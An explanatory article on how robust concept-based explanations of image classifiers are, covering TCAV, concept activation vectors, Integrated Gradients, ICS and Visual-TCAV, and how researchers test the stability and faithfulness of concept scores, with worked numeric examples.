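# How robust are concept-based explanations of neural networks to architecture, target class and attribution settings?

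## What is a concept-based explanation, and which choices can change it?

A concept-based explanation describes a neural network's behaviour using ideas that people already have words for. For a network that classifies photographs, it might be a number measuring how much stripes matter to the answer "zebra". Researchers disagree about what counts as a concept. *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (2024), a review of the field, by default counts any notion that natural language can describe ("ear", "fluffy", "fluffy ear"), but it also records definitions based on image regions and logical predicates. The methods that matter here define a concept more practically, as whatever the analyst's example pictures have in common.

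Many earlier explanations of image classifiers were saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influenced a single prediction. A map can highlight a zebra's flank without showing whether the stripes, the colour or the outline mattered. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) showed such maps to 50 people and asked them to rate how much a picture, and a caption written across it, had mattered to the network. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same paper introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), and much of the later work on concept scores builds on it.

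### Layers, activations and logits

An image classifier is a chain of layers. The first layer receives a photograph's pixel values, and each layer computes new numbers from the ones it receives. The numbers a layer produces for one photograph are its activation. In a convolutional network, a common design for images, the activation is a stack of grids called feature maps, one per channel. Each grid covers the picture and has high values where the picture contains a particular pattern. The last layer gives one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The target class is the class whose score the analyst wants to explain, in this case zebra.

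Concept methods split the network at one layer. The activation that photograph $x$ produces at that layer is $f(x)$, and $h_k$ is the function that the later layers apply to it, so $h_k(f(x))$ is the logit of class $k$. The question about stripes then becomes which direction the activation moves in when a picture gets stripier, and how that movement changes the zebra logit.

### A direction for stripes

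To find the direction, the analyst collects a set of pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. The sets can be small; Kim and colleagues sometimes used 30 concept pictures from an image search engine. The analyst runs both sets through the network as far as the chosen layer and records the activations. Each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension for each activation in the layer. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in that space from the random pictures towards the striped ones. Finding it doesn't require retraining the network or having an output class called "stripes".

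Kim and colleagues obtained the direction from a linear classifier, which fits a flat boundary between the striped points and the random points. The CAV is the vector of length 1 perpendicular to that boundary. A simpler method is to subtract the average of the random activations from the average of the striped ones.

$$v = \mu_{\text{striped}} - \mu_{\text{random}}$$

The two methods can disagree because the direction that best separates two sets of images may not be the direction in which they differ on average. Suppose that stripes raise channel 1 of a layer, while bright light raises channels 1 and 2 together. A classifier separates the sets best by subtracting channel 2 from channel 1, which cancels the effect of lighting. Its CAV therefore has a negative component along channel 2, even though stripes don't affect that channel. The difference of means points along channel 1 alone, provided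 that both sets contain the same mix of lighting.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, call such unrelated signals distractors. They used three datasets in which they controlled the concept, including skin-lesion photographs with an added timestamp, so they could compute the true direction and compare each CAV with it. Across all 13 convolutional layers of the VGG16 network, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, while the classifier was better at separating the two sets of examples. This is fairly direct evidence that a classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its CAV points the right way. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) and *ConEx* (2026) both use the difference of means and cite a 2019 comparison by Martin and Weller, who found this simpler method more consistent.

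But it has its own weakness, which is that the CAV also encodes brightness if the striped pictures are brighter on average than the random ones. *ICON decomposition* (2026) treats this as a general fault of CAV methods, where a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts.

### From direction to score

The next ingredient is the gradient of the zebra logit with respect to the activation. This is a list of rates, one for each number in the layer, and each rate gives the change in the logit per small change in that number. The dot product of the gradient with the CAV is the conceptual sensitivity:

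$$S(x) = \nabla h_{\text{zebra}}(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Moving the activation a small distance $\epsilon$ along the CAV changes the zebra logit by about $\epsilon \, S(x)$. A positive $S(x)$ means that a little more "stripe" would raise the logit for this photograph.

That is still a fact about one photograph. To get a fact about the class, Kim and colleagues take many zebra pictures and count how often the sensitivity is positive. The share is the TCAV score:

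$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of zebra images with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of zebra images}}$$

Researchers usually take a score near 1 to mean that the concept pushes predictions towards the class, a score near 0 to mean that it pushes them away from it, and a score near 0.5 to mean that it has no consistent effect (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026, *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*).

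If four zebra images have sensitivities to stripes of 0.90, 0.20, 0.01 and −0.01, three are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. A slightly different CAV might add 0.02 to all four, which would make every value positive and raise the score to 1.0. If it subtracted 0.02 instead, only two would stay positive and the score would fall to 0.5. Both changes in the score come from the two images on which stripes hardly matter. The average sensitivity would change only from 0.275 to 0.295 or 0.255, but the usual reading would be "stripes always help" at a score of 1.0 and "no consistent effect" at 0.5.

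Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, trace the problem to the hard cutoff at zero. They point out that more example images make the CAV more stable, but the sign can still flip at random for a concept with almost no influence. The cutoff also discards magnitude, so an image with a sensitivity of 0.90 counts the same as one with 0.01. De Santis and colleagues give the example of a golf ball, for which "grass" and "dimples" could have identical TCAV scores even if one contributes far more to the prediction.

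Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes of the sensitivities, but averaging them instead of counting their signs is not a reliable fix. Sensitivity has no natural scale, and a gradient can badly misstate how much a concept contributed.

### Saturation, and the method meant to cure it

A gradient describes how the output would respond to a small change in the input. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, note that moving along a CAV with a high sensitivity might raise a prediction from 0.1 to 0.9, or only from 0.9 to 0.92. A gradient can also understate a concept's importance because of saturation, which occurs when a picture already contains so much evidence for zebra that more stripes don't raise the prediction. The gradient can then be close to zero even if the prediction came entirely from the stripes.

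*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how a gradient can fail to reflect an input's contribution, using the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output of 1 is due entirely to $x$.

Real networks do the same. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) ran thirty photographs through GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier, at every brightness from black to normal. For all thirty, the score of the winning class flattened out as the brightness rose, and for most it did so by about a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers flattened too, so the effect is not due only to softmax, which squashes large values. Conceptual sensitivity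 uses gradients at full brightness, where the curve is flat.

Integrated Gradients (IG) is their remedy. The analyst picks a baseline $x'$, a reference point meant to stand for missing information, such as an all-black image. The method then follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way. For input feature $i$ of a network output $F$, the attribution is

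$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the toy function, with the baseline at 0 and the input at 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the attribution comes to 1. That equals the whole change in output, and the match is no accident. IG satisfies a property called completeness:

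$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

The attributions always add up to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline, so they are in the same units as the score, unlike the sensitivities.

Completeness does not help in choosing the baseline, however. In the toy example, moving the baseline to 0.5 lowers the attribution of $x$ to 0.5, and moving it to 1 lowers the attribution to zero. All three attributions are complete, because each exactly equals the change in output from its own baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal, and they use a black image for object recognition. A perfectly black pixel in a zebra's black stripe equals that baseline, so $x_i - x'_i$ is zero and the pixel gets no attribution, however much the network depends on it.

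A computer cannot evaluate the integral exactly, so it samples the path at a finite number of points, the path steps. With $m$ steps the approximation is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m} (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

In the toy example, five steps from a baseline of 0 land on 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Only two fall on the slope, so the attribution comes out as 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps, it is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the actual change in output. They advise analysts to compare the two and add steps if they do not match.

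IG is regarded as the principled choice because Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that accumulate gradients along a single path, only the straight line always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) rightly cautions that such proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. The analyst also supplies the baseline, which none of the axioms determines.

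Integrated gradients (IG) can be computed on a network's internal activations as well as on pixels. The path then runs from a baseline activation to the real one, and combining the result with a concept activation vector (CAV) yields scores such as Schrouff and colleagues' Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity and the concept attribution of Visual-TCAV.

### What the analyst has to decide

A tutorial for Captum, a software library for attribution methods, runs the full zebra example in code that makes the choices easy to see. The network is GoogLeNet and the target class is zebra. The tutorial examines three neighbouring layers, using 120 striped pictures, sets of 120 random pictures and 50 zebra photographs. Instead of using the plain gradient, it averages gradients along an IG path, with the library's default baseline and 5 steps, well below the range that Sundararajan and colleagues suggest.

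The sign count for stripes is 0.98 or 1.0 in all three layers, whichever of two random sets is used to train the CAV. The tutorial also prints a score that keeps the magnitudes, which is far less steady. In the middle layer it is 2.20 with one random set and 1.08 with the other, although only the random pictures and any chance element in training the classifier differed. The sign count is the steadier score here, but it was the less steady one for the four zebra images above. Sign counts become less steady as more of the sensitivities fall close to zero.

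Each decision enters the calculation at a different place:

| Choice | What it alters |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Which layers exist, and how the network gets from them to the logit |
| Layer | The space in which the CAV lies, and the part of the network that supplies the gradient |
| Target class | The logit in the gradient, and the images that the score summarises |
| Baseline | Where the IG path starts, and so the change in output to be shared out |
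| Path steps | How closely the sum approximates the integral |
| Example images | The direction of the CAV |

The baseline and path steps matter only to scores that use IG, which the original TCAV does not. The choices also depend on each other. Changing the architecture changes the layers, so every CAV has to be rebuilt in a new space. Even within one network, the choice of layer matters. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) derives conditions under which CAVs for the same concept in two layers are inconsistent, and shows that a CAV can also depend on where in the picture the concept appears. In a milder case, Kim and colleagues found that the concept "dotted" got a high TCAV score for zebra in one GoogLeNet layer, and only a significance test over repeated runs ruled out that result.

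### A steady score can still be wrong

Stability and faithfulness are different properties of a concept score. Stability is how little the score changes when a setting or a random sample changes. (*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) uses the word more narrowly, for explanations of neighbouring inputs.) Faithfulness is how well the score matches what the network uses. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and they argue that human judgement can test only plausibility. People expect stripes to matter for recognising zebras, for example, so a high score for stripes looks right whether or not the method works.

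Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that an explanation can be stable without reflecting anything the network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and recomputed its saliency maps. The maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation did not change, even though the network had lost everything it had learned. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which needs no trained network. In IG's maps, the outline of a bird stayed visible through much of the randomisation, but the pattern of positive and negative attributions stopped correlating with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random.

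Concept scores can fail in a similar way. Schrouff and colleagues trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in pictures where the colour, red or green, was irrelevant. The network classified every test image correctly, but colour still got a statistically significant TCAV score in two of the three layers. A classifier could read colour off the activations, and the network's sensitivities to colour were small but consistently skewed towards one sign. TCAV counts only the signs of the sensitivities, not their size. Repeating the run with more pictures would not obviously help, since the error does not come from noise.

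Some changes in a score reflect real differences between networks, so not every change is a defect. Kim and colleagues built a dataset of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture, and trained four networks on versions in which different shares of the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions, where a network that had relied on the captions would do badly. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as more of the captions were wrong, and the TCAV score for the picture concept grew with it. An identical cucumber score for all four networks would have been wrong for some of them. The test is small and its ground truth is approximate, but it provides independent evidence of what each network used, which most comparisons between networks lack.

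Many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg list but do not defend. On that view, a method that explains two agreeing models differently must be unfaithful. Whether this holds depends on which inputs the models agree on. For example, if every picture in a test set has a correct caption, a network that reads captions and a network that recognises animals can agree on the whole set and differ only when the captions are removed. Equal accuracy on a benchmark is therefore no reason to expect equal concept scores.

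Agreement on every possible image would be a stronger condition, and IG at the pixels gives identical attributions to networks that meet it. This guarantee does not hold at layers inside the network. One network may finish detecting stripes before the chosen layer and the other after it, in which case their activations, CAVs and gradients all differ. Whether the two scores should match depends on whether the analyst is asking about the function the networks share or how each network computes it.

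## How do Integrated Gradients give a concept a score?

Integrated Gradients (IG) assigns an attribution to each number in a layer, but a concept is a direction that combines many of those numbers. Schrouff and colleagues and De Santis and colleagues use different methods to turn these attributions into a score for the direction, and both groups tested how much their score changes with the baseline or the architecture. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing what each score adds up.

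### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

A layer with $d$ activations has $d$ axes, but any other set of $d$ perpendicular axes describes the same points. Suppose the first of the new axes is the CAV $v$, with length 1. IG can give that axis an attribution just as it would a pixel, and this attribution is Schrouff and colleagues' Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS). If $a$ is the picture's activation, $a'$ the baseline's activation, and $p_k$ the function that turns an activation into the probability of class $k$, then

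$$\text{ICS}_k = \big[(a-a')\cdot v\big]\int_0^1 \nabla p_k\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\cdot v\;d\alpha$$

The bracket is the distance from the baseline to the picture, measured along the CAV. The integral is the average conceptual sensitivity of the probability over the whole path, whereas De Santis and colleagues use the logit. A picture with no more "stripe" in it than the baseline scores zero, however sensitive the network is to stripes. Schrouff and colleagues describe ICS as a projection of IG onto the CAV. That description is fair, but taking the dot product of the finished IG values with the CAV usually gives a different number.

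ICS can be negative even when the sensitivity is positive. If the picture has less stripe than the baseline, the bracket is negative, and the negative score means that the lack of stripes has lowered the probability of the class. Reversing the CAV flips the sign of both factors, so the score stays the same as long as the baseline does. "Vertical" and "horizontal" therefore get the same ICS if their CAVs are exact opposites. The sign depended on the picture in Schrouff and colleagues' network for bar orientation, where the orientation concept scored close to 0.5 on vertical bars and close to −0.5 on horizontal ones.

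For a whole class, they average ICS over many images. They don't count signs.

IG's completeness still holds for the sum over all $d$ axes, but ICS reports only one axis's term, which can be larger than the total. For example, suppose a network's logit equals the first activation minus the second, and the CAV points along the first. The baseline has a logit of 0, which in a two-class network is a probability of 0.5. The picture lies 5 units further along the first activation and 4 further along the second, so its logit is 1 and its probability is 0.731. The probability rises by 0.231, but the concept's ICS is 1.155 and the other axis gets −0.924. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that the score is unbounded, although they rarely saw a value above 1.

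### Two cases with an exact answer

In two situations the integral disappears, and the formulas that remain explain a good deal of how ICS behaves.

The first is the last layer of a network with only two answers, "zebra" and "not zebra". Here the network takes a weighted sum of the activations and passes it through the sigmoid function $\sigma$, which converts any logit into a probability:

$$p(a)=\sigma(z), \qquad z = w\cdot a+b$$

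Schrouff and colleagues pair this with an entropy-maximising baseline, the nearest activation at which the network is undecided. It lies straight back along the weight vector $w$:

$$a' = a - z\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

The first factor of ICS is then $z\,(w\cdot v)/\lVert w\rVert^2$. Along the path the logit climbs evenly from 0 to $z$, so the second factor is

$$\int_0^1 \sigma'(\alpha z)\,(w\cdot v)\,d\alpha = (w\cdot v)\,\frac{\sigma(z)-0.5}{z}$$

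When the two are multiplied, $z$ cancels:

$$\text{ICS} = \left(\frac{w\cdot v}{\lVert w\rVert}\right)^2\big(p(a)-0.5\big) = \cos^2(v,w)\,\big(p(a)-0.5\big)$$

The angle between the CAV and $w$ affects the score twice, because it determines both how far the path travels along the CAV and how steeply the probability rises in that direction.

Suppose the logit is 3, so the probability is 0.953, and the CAV lies 60° from $w$. The squared cosine is 0.25 and ICS is 0.113. If the analyst's example pictures had instead produced a CAV at 70°, ICS would be 0.053, less than half as much, for the same network and photograph. For a CAV that starts out parallel to $w$, the same 10° shift lowers ICS by only 3%.

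TCAV behaves very differently in this layer because the gradient of the logit is $w$ for every picture. The sensitivity $w\cdot v$ therefore always has the same sign, and the TCAV score is exactly 1 at 60°, at 70° and even at 89°, but 0 at 91°. An irrelevant concept, whose CAV is nearly perpendicular to $w$, can never score the 0.5 that is supposed to mark irrelevance. Schrouff and colleagues found that the TCAV scores of irrelevant concepts flipped between 0 and 1 as they resampled the example pictures. ICS at 89° is about 0.0001, which is sensible for a concept that is almost irrelevant.

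But the squared cosine also shrinks a relevant concept's score if its CAV is badly estimated, and Schrouff and colleagues warn that the result can be "dramatically small". In a layer with 2,048 activations, the squared cosine between a randomly chosen direction and $w$ averages 1/2,048. A near-zero ICS can therefore mean either that the network ignores the concept or that the analyst failed to find it.

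A square is also never negative, so with this baseline the sign of ICS depends only on the prediction. On a photograph that the network confidently calls a zebra, every concept scores zero or more, including concepts that count against zebra. For example, a CAV at 120° from $w$ gets the same 0.113 as one at 60°. The positive score is correct in that the picture contains less of the opposing concept than the baseline does, but it will mislead a reader who takes "positive" to mean "supports zebra".

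The second exact case holds for any layer and any number of classes. The baseline is now the picture's own activation with a fixed amount $\lambda$ of the concept subtracted:

$$a' = a-\lambda v$$

Since $a-a'=\lambda v$, the bracket equals $\lambda$. The path runs along the CAV and nowhere else, so the average sensitivity on it is the change in probability divided by $\lambda$, and

$$\text{ICS}_k = \lambda\cdot\frac{p_k(a)-p_k(a-\lambda v)}{\lambda} = p_k(a)-p_k(a-\lambda v)$$

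ICS reduces to the drop in probability when the analyst removes some of the concept, so computing it takes two runs of the later layers and no gradients. The other axes contribute nothing because the path never moves along them. The formula for ICS holds only if the CAV has length 1, although Schrouff and colleagues state in their supplement that it need not. The derivation includes the CAV in a set of unit-length axes, and a CAV of length 2 would make ICS four times the drop in probability.

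With this baseline, a positive score does mean that the concept supports the class, so the meaning of the sign of ICS depends on the baseline. The size of the score also depends on the baseline. In the 60° example, if $w$ has length 1, subtracting 2 units of the concept gives an ICS of 0.072 and subtracting 6 gives 0.453.

### Visual-TCAV, step by step

De Santis and colleagues keep the original axes of a convolutional layer. They compute IG for every activation in the layer and then estimate which attributions belong to the concept. An invented layer with three channels and two locations (a zebra's flank and the grass behind it) illustrates the calculation.

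| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled CAV for stripes | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Activation on the flank | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Activation on the grass | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| IG for zebra, flank | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| IG for zebra, grass | 1 | −2 | 2 |

The first step is to compute the pooled CAV by averaging the difference-of-means CAV over all locations. This leaves one number $c_k$ for each channel, so it no longer matters where the stripes were in the example pictures.

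Next comes a concept map, which shows where in this photograph the network detects the concept. If $A_{k,ij}$ is the activation of channel $k$ at location $(i,j)$, the map is

$$M_{ij}=\text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k c_k\,A_{k,ij}\Big)$$

The flank gets $12+2-1=13$ and the grass gets $4+2-4=2$. To make such values comparable between photographs, the method rescales them between two bounds, $\ell$ and $u$, and clips whatever falls outside:

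$$\hat M_{ij} = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \frac{M_{ij}-\ell}{u-\ell}\right)\right)$$

To get the upper bound, De Santis and colleagues compute a map for each example picture of the concept, summarise each map by its contraharmonic mean (the sum of the squares divided by the sum), and take the median of these means. They get the lower bound in the same way from the random pictures. The contraharmonic mean gives more weight to high values. For the map with 13 and 2 it is 11.5, whereas the ordinary mean is 7.5. With bounds of 0 and 10, the flank gets a value of 1 and the grass 0.2.

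De Santis and colleagues show that the choice of the two bounds matters. They trained a small network on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, each with a letter tag for its class, and compared the concept maps for a tag with the tag's true position. For the cucumber tag, bounds based on the ordinary mean raised the error from 0.045 to 0.106. Rescaling each map by its own minimum and maximum located the tag about as well as the contraharmonic bounds did. On pictures without the tag, however, the map's average value was 0.44 instead of 0.003, because this rescaling always sets the map's highest value to 1.

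The third step applies IG to the zebra logit along a path from all-zero feature maps to the real ones. This gives each channel an attribution at each location. By completeness, the attributions add up to the rise in the logit along the path, which is 10 in the invented layer.

The method then sets negative attributions to zero. Here that removes the −2, and the remaining attributions add up to 12. (In a network with a single two-way output, such as De Santis and colleagues' gender classifier, the positive attributions go to one class and the negative ones to the other.)

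The method then puts the classes' logit rises on a scale from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest, and scales each class's attributions to add up to its value on that scale. If zebra's rise of 10 is the largest, the method divides zebra's attributions by 12 so that they add up to 1. If the smallest rise is 0 and the logit for "horse" rose by 5, the attributions for horse add up to 0.5, and no concept can score higher than 0.5 for horse.

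Finally the method combines the pieces. It sets the negative entries of the pooled CAV to zero and rescales the rest, so that the channel weights $\hat c_k$ are 1, 0.5 and 0. The concept attribution for class $t$ is

$$\text{Attr}_t=\sum_{i,j}\hat M_{ij}\sum_k \hat c_k\,\widehat{\text{IG}}^{\,t}_{k,ij}$$

where $\widehat{\text{IG}}^{\,t}$ stands for the rescaled attributions. The flank contributes $1\times(6+1+0)/12$ and the grass $0.2\times(1+0+0)/12$, so stripes score 0.60 for zebra. In words, 60% of the positive credit for zebra lies in channels and places that match the concept. Averaging over a class's images gives the global score, as it does for ICS.

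### What the differences do to the answer

The choice between probabilities and logits has the largest consequences. Softmax makes each probability depend on every logit. If $S_j$ is the sensitivity of class $j$'s logit to the concept, then the sensitivity of the probability is

$$\nabla p_k\cdot v = p_k\sum_{j\neq k}p_j\,(S_k-S_j)$$

*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same identity for the heatmaps of Grad-CAM, a saliency method that weights feature maps by their gradients. Suppose the network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for zebra and 0.1 for horse. "Four legs" raises both logits at a rate of 2, while "stripes" raises zebra's at a rate of 2 and lowers horse's at a rate of 1. The two concepts look equally important when measured on the zebra logit, but the zebra probability has a sensitivity of 0.27 to stripes and 0 to four legs.

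Similar classes often share evidence of this sort. Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) used IG in *Contrastive Concept Importance* to explain the difference between two logits in a ResNet50 network. For beagle and English foxhound, two classes the network often confuses, several important concepts raised both logits, so their effects on the difference partly cancelled. A score based on one logit would count their full effect on that logit.

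*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) points to a deeper problem with logits. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and the amount can vary from picture to picture. Two networks can therefore make identical predictions and still have very different logit gradients. Visual-TCAV's rescaling cancels the effect on each class's total, but not on how the method divides that total among the channels. Suppose the later layers of a second network add the same amount to every logit. If this amount depends only on channel 3 and adds 12 to that channel's attributions, the probabilities are the same and zebra's total is still 1, but the score for stripes falls from 0.60 to 0.30. Lerma and Lucas favour probabilities for methods that integrate along a path, so by their reasoning ICS explains the more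 appropriate quantity. They favour logits for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients can vanish when the output saturates. Their argument is algebraic, and they don't show two trained networks that differ in this way, so it's unclear how much the problem matters in practice.

Because Visual-TCAV discards negative attributions, a concept that counts against a class can score no lower than one the network ignores. For example, the network trained on tagged pictures learned to call a picture a zebra when the cucumber and taxi tags were absent. The cucumber tag was therefore strong evidence against zebra, but a positive-only score cannot show that. Discarding negative attributions also changes the scores of other concepts. With the signs kept, the total in the invented layer would be 10 and stripes would score 0.70. They score 0.60 because removing the −2 increases the total by which the method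 divides.

The rescaling is easier to defend, because some networks produce larger logits than others, and doubling every logit doesn't change Visual-TCAV's scores. It would raise the ICS score at 60° from 0.113 to 0.124, because the probabilities become more extreme. But the rescaling also gives the winning class a total of 1 whether its logit rose by 2 or by 20, so a low-confidence prediction counts as much as a high-confidence one in the average over a class.

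### Why the scores do not add up to the prediction

The scores for stripes, grass and four legs are not shares of one prediction in either method, even though IG is complete.

In Visual-TCAV, the same attribution can count toward two concepts. Suppose the analyst adds the concept "black and white", with the same map as stripes but channel weights of 1, 1 and 0. It scores 0.68, which brings the sum with the 0.60 for stripes to 1.28, although the total for zebra was 1. Other attributions may count toward no concept, as with channel 3 here. De Santis and colleagues say that their attributions are not additive, and that the method cannot show whether a set of concepts covers everything the network has learned.

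ICS has the same problem. With the entropy-maximising baseline, the scores of a full set of perpendicular CAVs would add up to exactly the change in probability, because their squared cosines with $w$ add up to 1. But real concepts overlap, so their scores can add up to more than the change. In the earlier example, two CAVs that each lie 30° from $w$ score 0.339 each, or 0.679 together, although the probability rose by only 0.453. With the baseline that subtracts the concept, each concept starts from a different baseline, so there is no common total to divide.

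In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) limit how far the summed concept attributions can be from the prediction, for methods that translate a layer into a list of concept values and can rebuild the layer from that list. The gap is at most the sum of two errors. The first is the change in the network's output when the rebuilt layer replaces the real one. The second arises when the output is not a weighted sum of the concept values. It vanishes for a logit computed directly from the last layer if the rebuilding step is linear, but applying softmax generally brings it back. Their result covers simpler attribution rules than IG. Because IG's completeness also holds for nonlinear functions, applying IG to the concept values would leave only the first error.

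Visser and colleagues split the last layer before the output into ten concepts per class and apply IG to the amount of each. *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) does the same for many layers, with eight times as many concept vectors as channels and a remainder that the concepts cannot rebuild. In both methods, the attributions add up to the change in the output computed from the rebuilt layer, which may differ from the real one. Visser and colleagues therefore advise caution about the absolute size of their scores and put more trust in the ranking and the signs.

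*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses "completeness" in a different sense, to mean how well a set of concepts can recover the network's predictions. It divides this measure among the concepts, so their importance values add up to a score for the whole set rather than to the logit of one photograph.

An analyst who wants to divide a network's whole output among concepts must usually use concepts found by an algorithm, such as Visser and colleagues' "concept 2", and then work out what they depict. ICS and Visual-TCAV let the analyst score a chosen concept, such as stripes, directly, but they don't show what the other concepts would have scored. Participants in Schrouff and colleagues' user study questioned whether the chosen concepts covered enough, and whether scores of zero meant that the network would not predict "zebra".

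## How do researchers test whether a concept score is reliable?

Researchers test concept scores in two ways. In a stability test, they change one setting, such as the baseline, and measure how much the scores change. In a known-answer test, they build a case where they already know whether the network uses the concept, and check whether the score is correct. A stability test works on any network and any photographs, but it can't detect a score that is consistently wrong. A known-answer test can, though it usually needs artificial pictures and specially trained networks.

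### Changing one setting

De Santis and colleagues used the same procedure to test Visual-TCAV's baseline and its number of path steps. They took three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and five pairs of concept and class, such as "striped" for zebra and "brass" for French horn. For 200 images per pair, they computed the concept attribution in seven layers with a reference setting, then again with a different one, and summarised the changes with two statistics.

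The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the change. If image $i$ scores $s_i$ with the reference setting and $s'_i$ with the new one, then over $n$ images

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lvert s_i-s'_i\rvert$$

The MAE has the same units as the score, so readers need to know the typical score to interpret it. An MAE of 0.02 is small for a concept that scores 0.60, but for one that scores 0.02 it is as large as the score itself.

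Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$, compares the order of the scores and ignores their size. The analyst ranks the images by score under each setting, and $d_i$ is the difference between image $i$'s two ranks. If no scores tie,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A value of 1 means that the order stayed the same, and −1 means that it reversed.

It is sensible to report both statistics, because they can lead to opposite conclusions. If three images score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 with one setting and 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 with another, the order is the same, so $\rho$ is 1, but every score has risen by 0.10 and the lowest has doubled. If scores of 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32 become 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30, the order reverses, so $\rho$ is −1, but the MAE is only 0.013.

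Even the two together leave out something that most analysts want to know, which is whether stripes still matter more than grass. De Santis and colleagues' $\rho$ compares the order of images for one concept, not the order of concepts. In this invented example, both concepts have a $\rho$ of 1 and an MAE of 0.10:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes, reference setting | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
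| Stripes, new setting | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Grass, reference setting | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Grass, new setting | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

Stripes rank first under the reference setting, but grass ranks first under the new one. De Santis and colleagues' five pairs include only one concept per class, so their experiment could not have detected a swap like this.

The choice of reference also matters. For path steps, the setting with the most steps is a reasonable standard. There is no similar standard for baselines, so a small MAE between two of them shows only that they produce similar scores.

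Other stability tests change the images instead of the attribution settings. *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability* (2026) computes a concept's score with real example images and again with computer-generated ones, then reports the absolute difference. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, ran automatic concept-extraction methods on different subsets of 1,000 images and measured how closely each method's concept vectors matched across subsets.

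Fel and colleagues' results are a good reason not to choose a method for its stability alone. In a ResNet50, K-means clustering had an instability of 0.08, compared with 0.38 for principal component analysis (PCA). But K-means was the worst of their three methods at reconstructing the layer's activations from its concepts, with a relative error of 0.66, and PCA was the best, at 0.54. The other two networks they tested showed the same reversal. Even a method that gave every concept a score of zero would have an MAE of zero, whatever the analyst changed.

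### Building a case with a known answer

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "ground truth": the features that determine the correct label, and the features that influence the model's prediction. For example, the correct label "zebra" may depend on an animal's stripes, but a network could have learned to recognise the grass behind it. A faithful score for that network would be high for grass and low for stripes.

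For ordinary photographs, nobody knows in advance which features a network uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) avoids this problem by using drawn shapes on cluttered backgrounds, with the same distribution of backgrounds for all six classes. The background therefore carries no information about the class, so a network that classifies well must be using the shape. Researchers have applied similar reasoning to concept scores with two older datasets, BARS and BAM.

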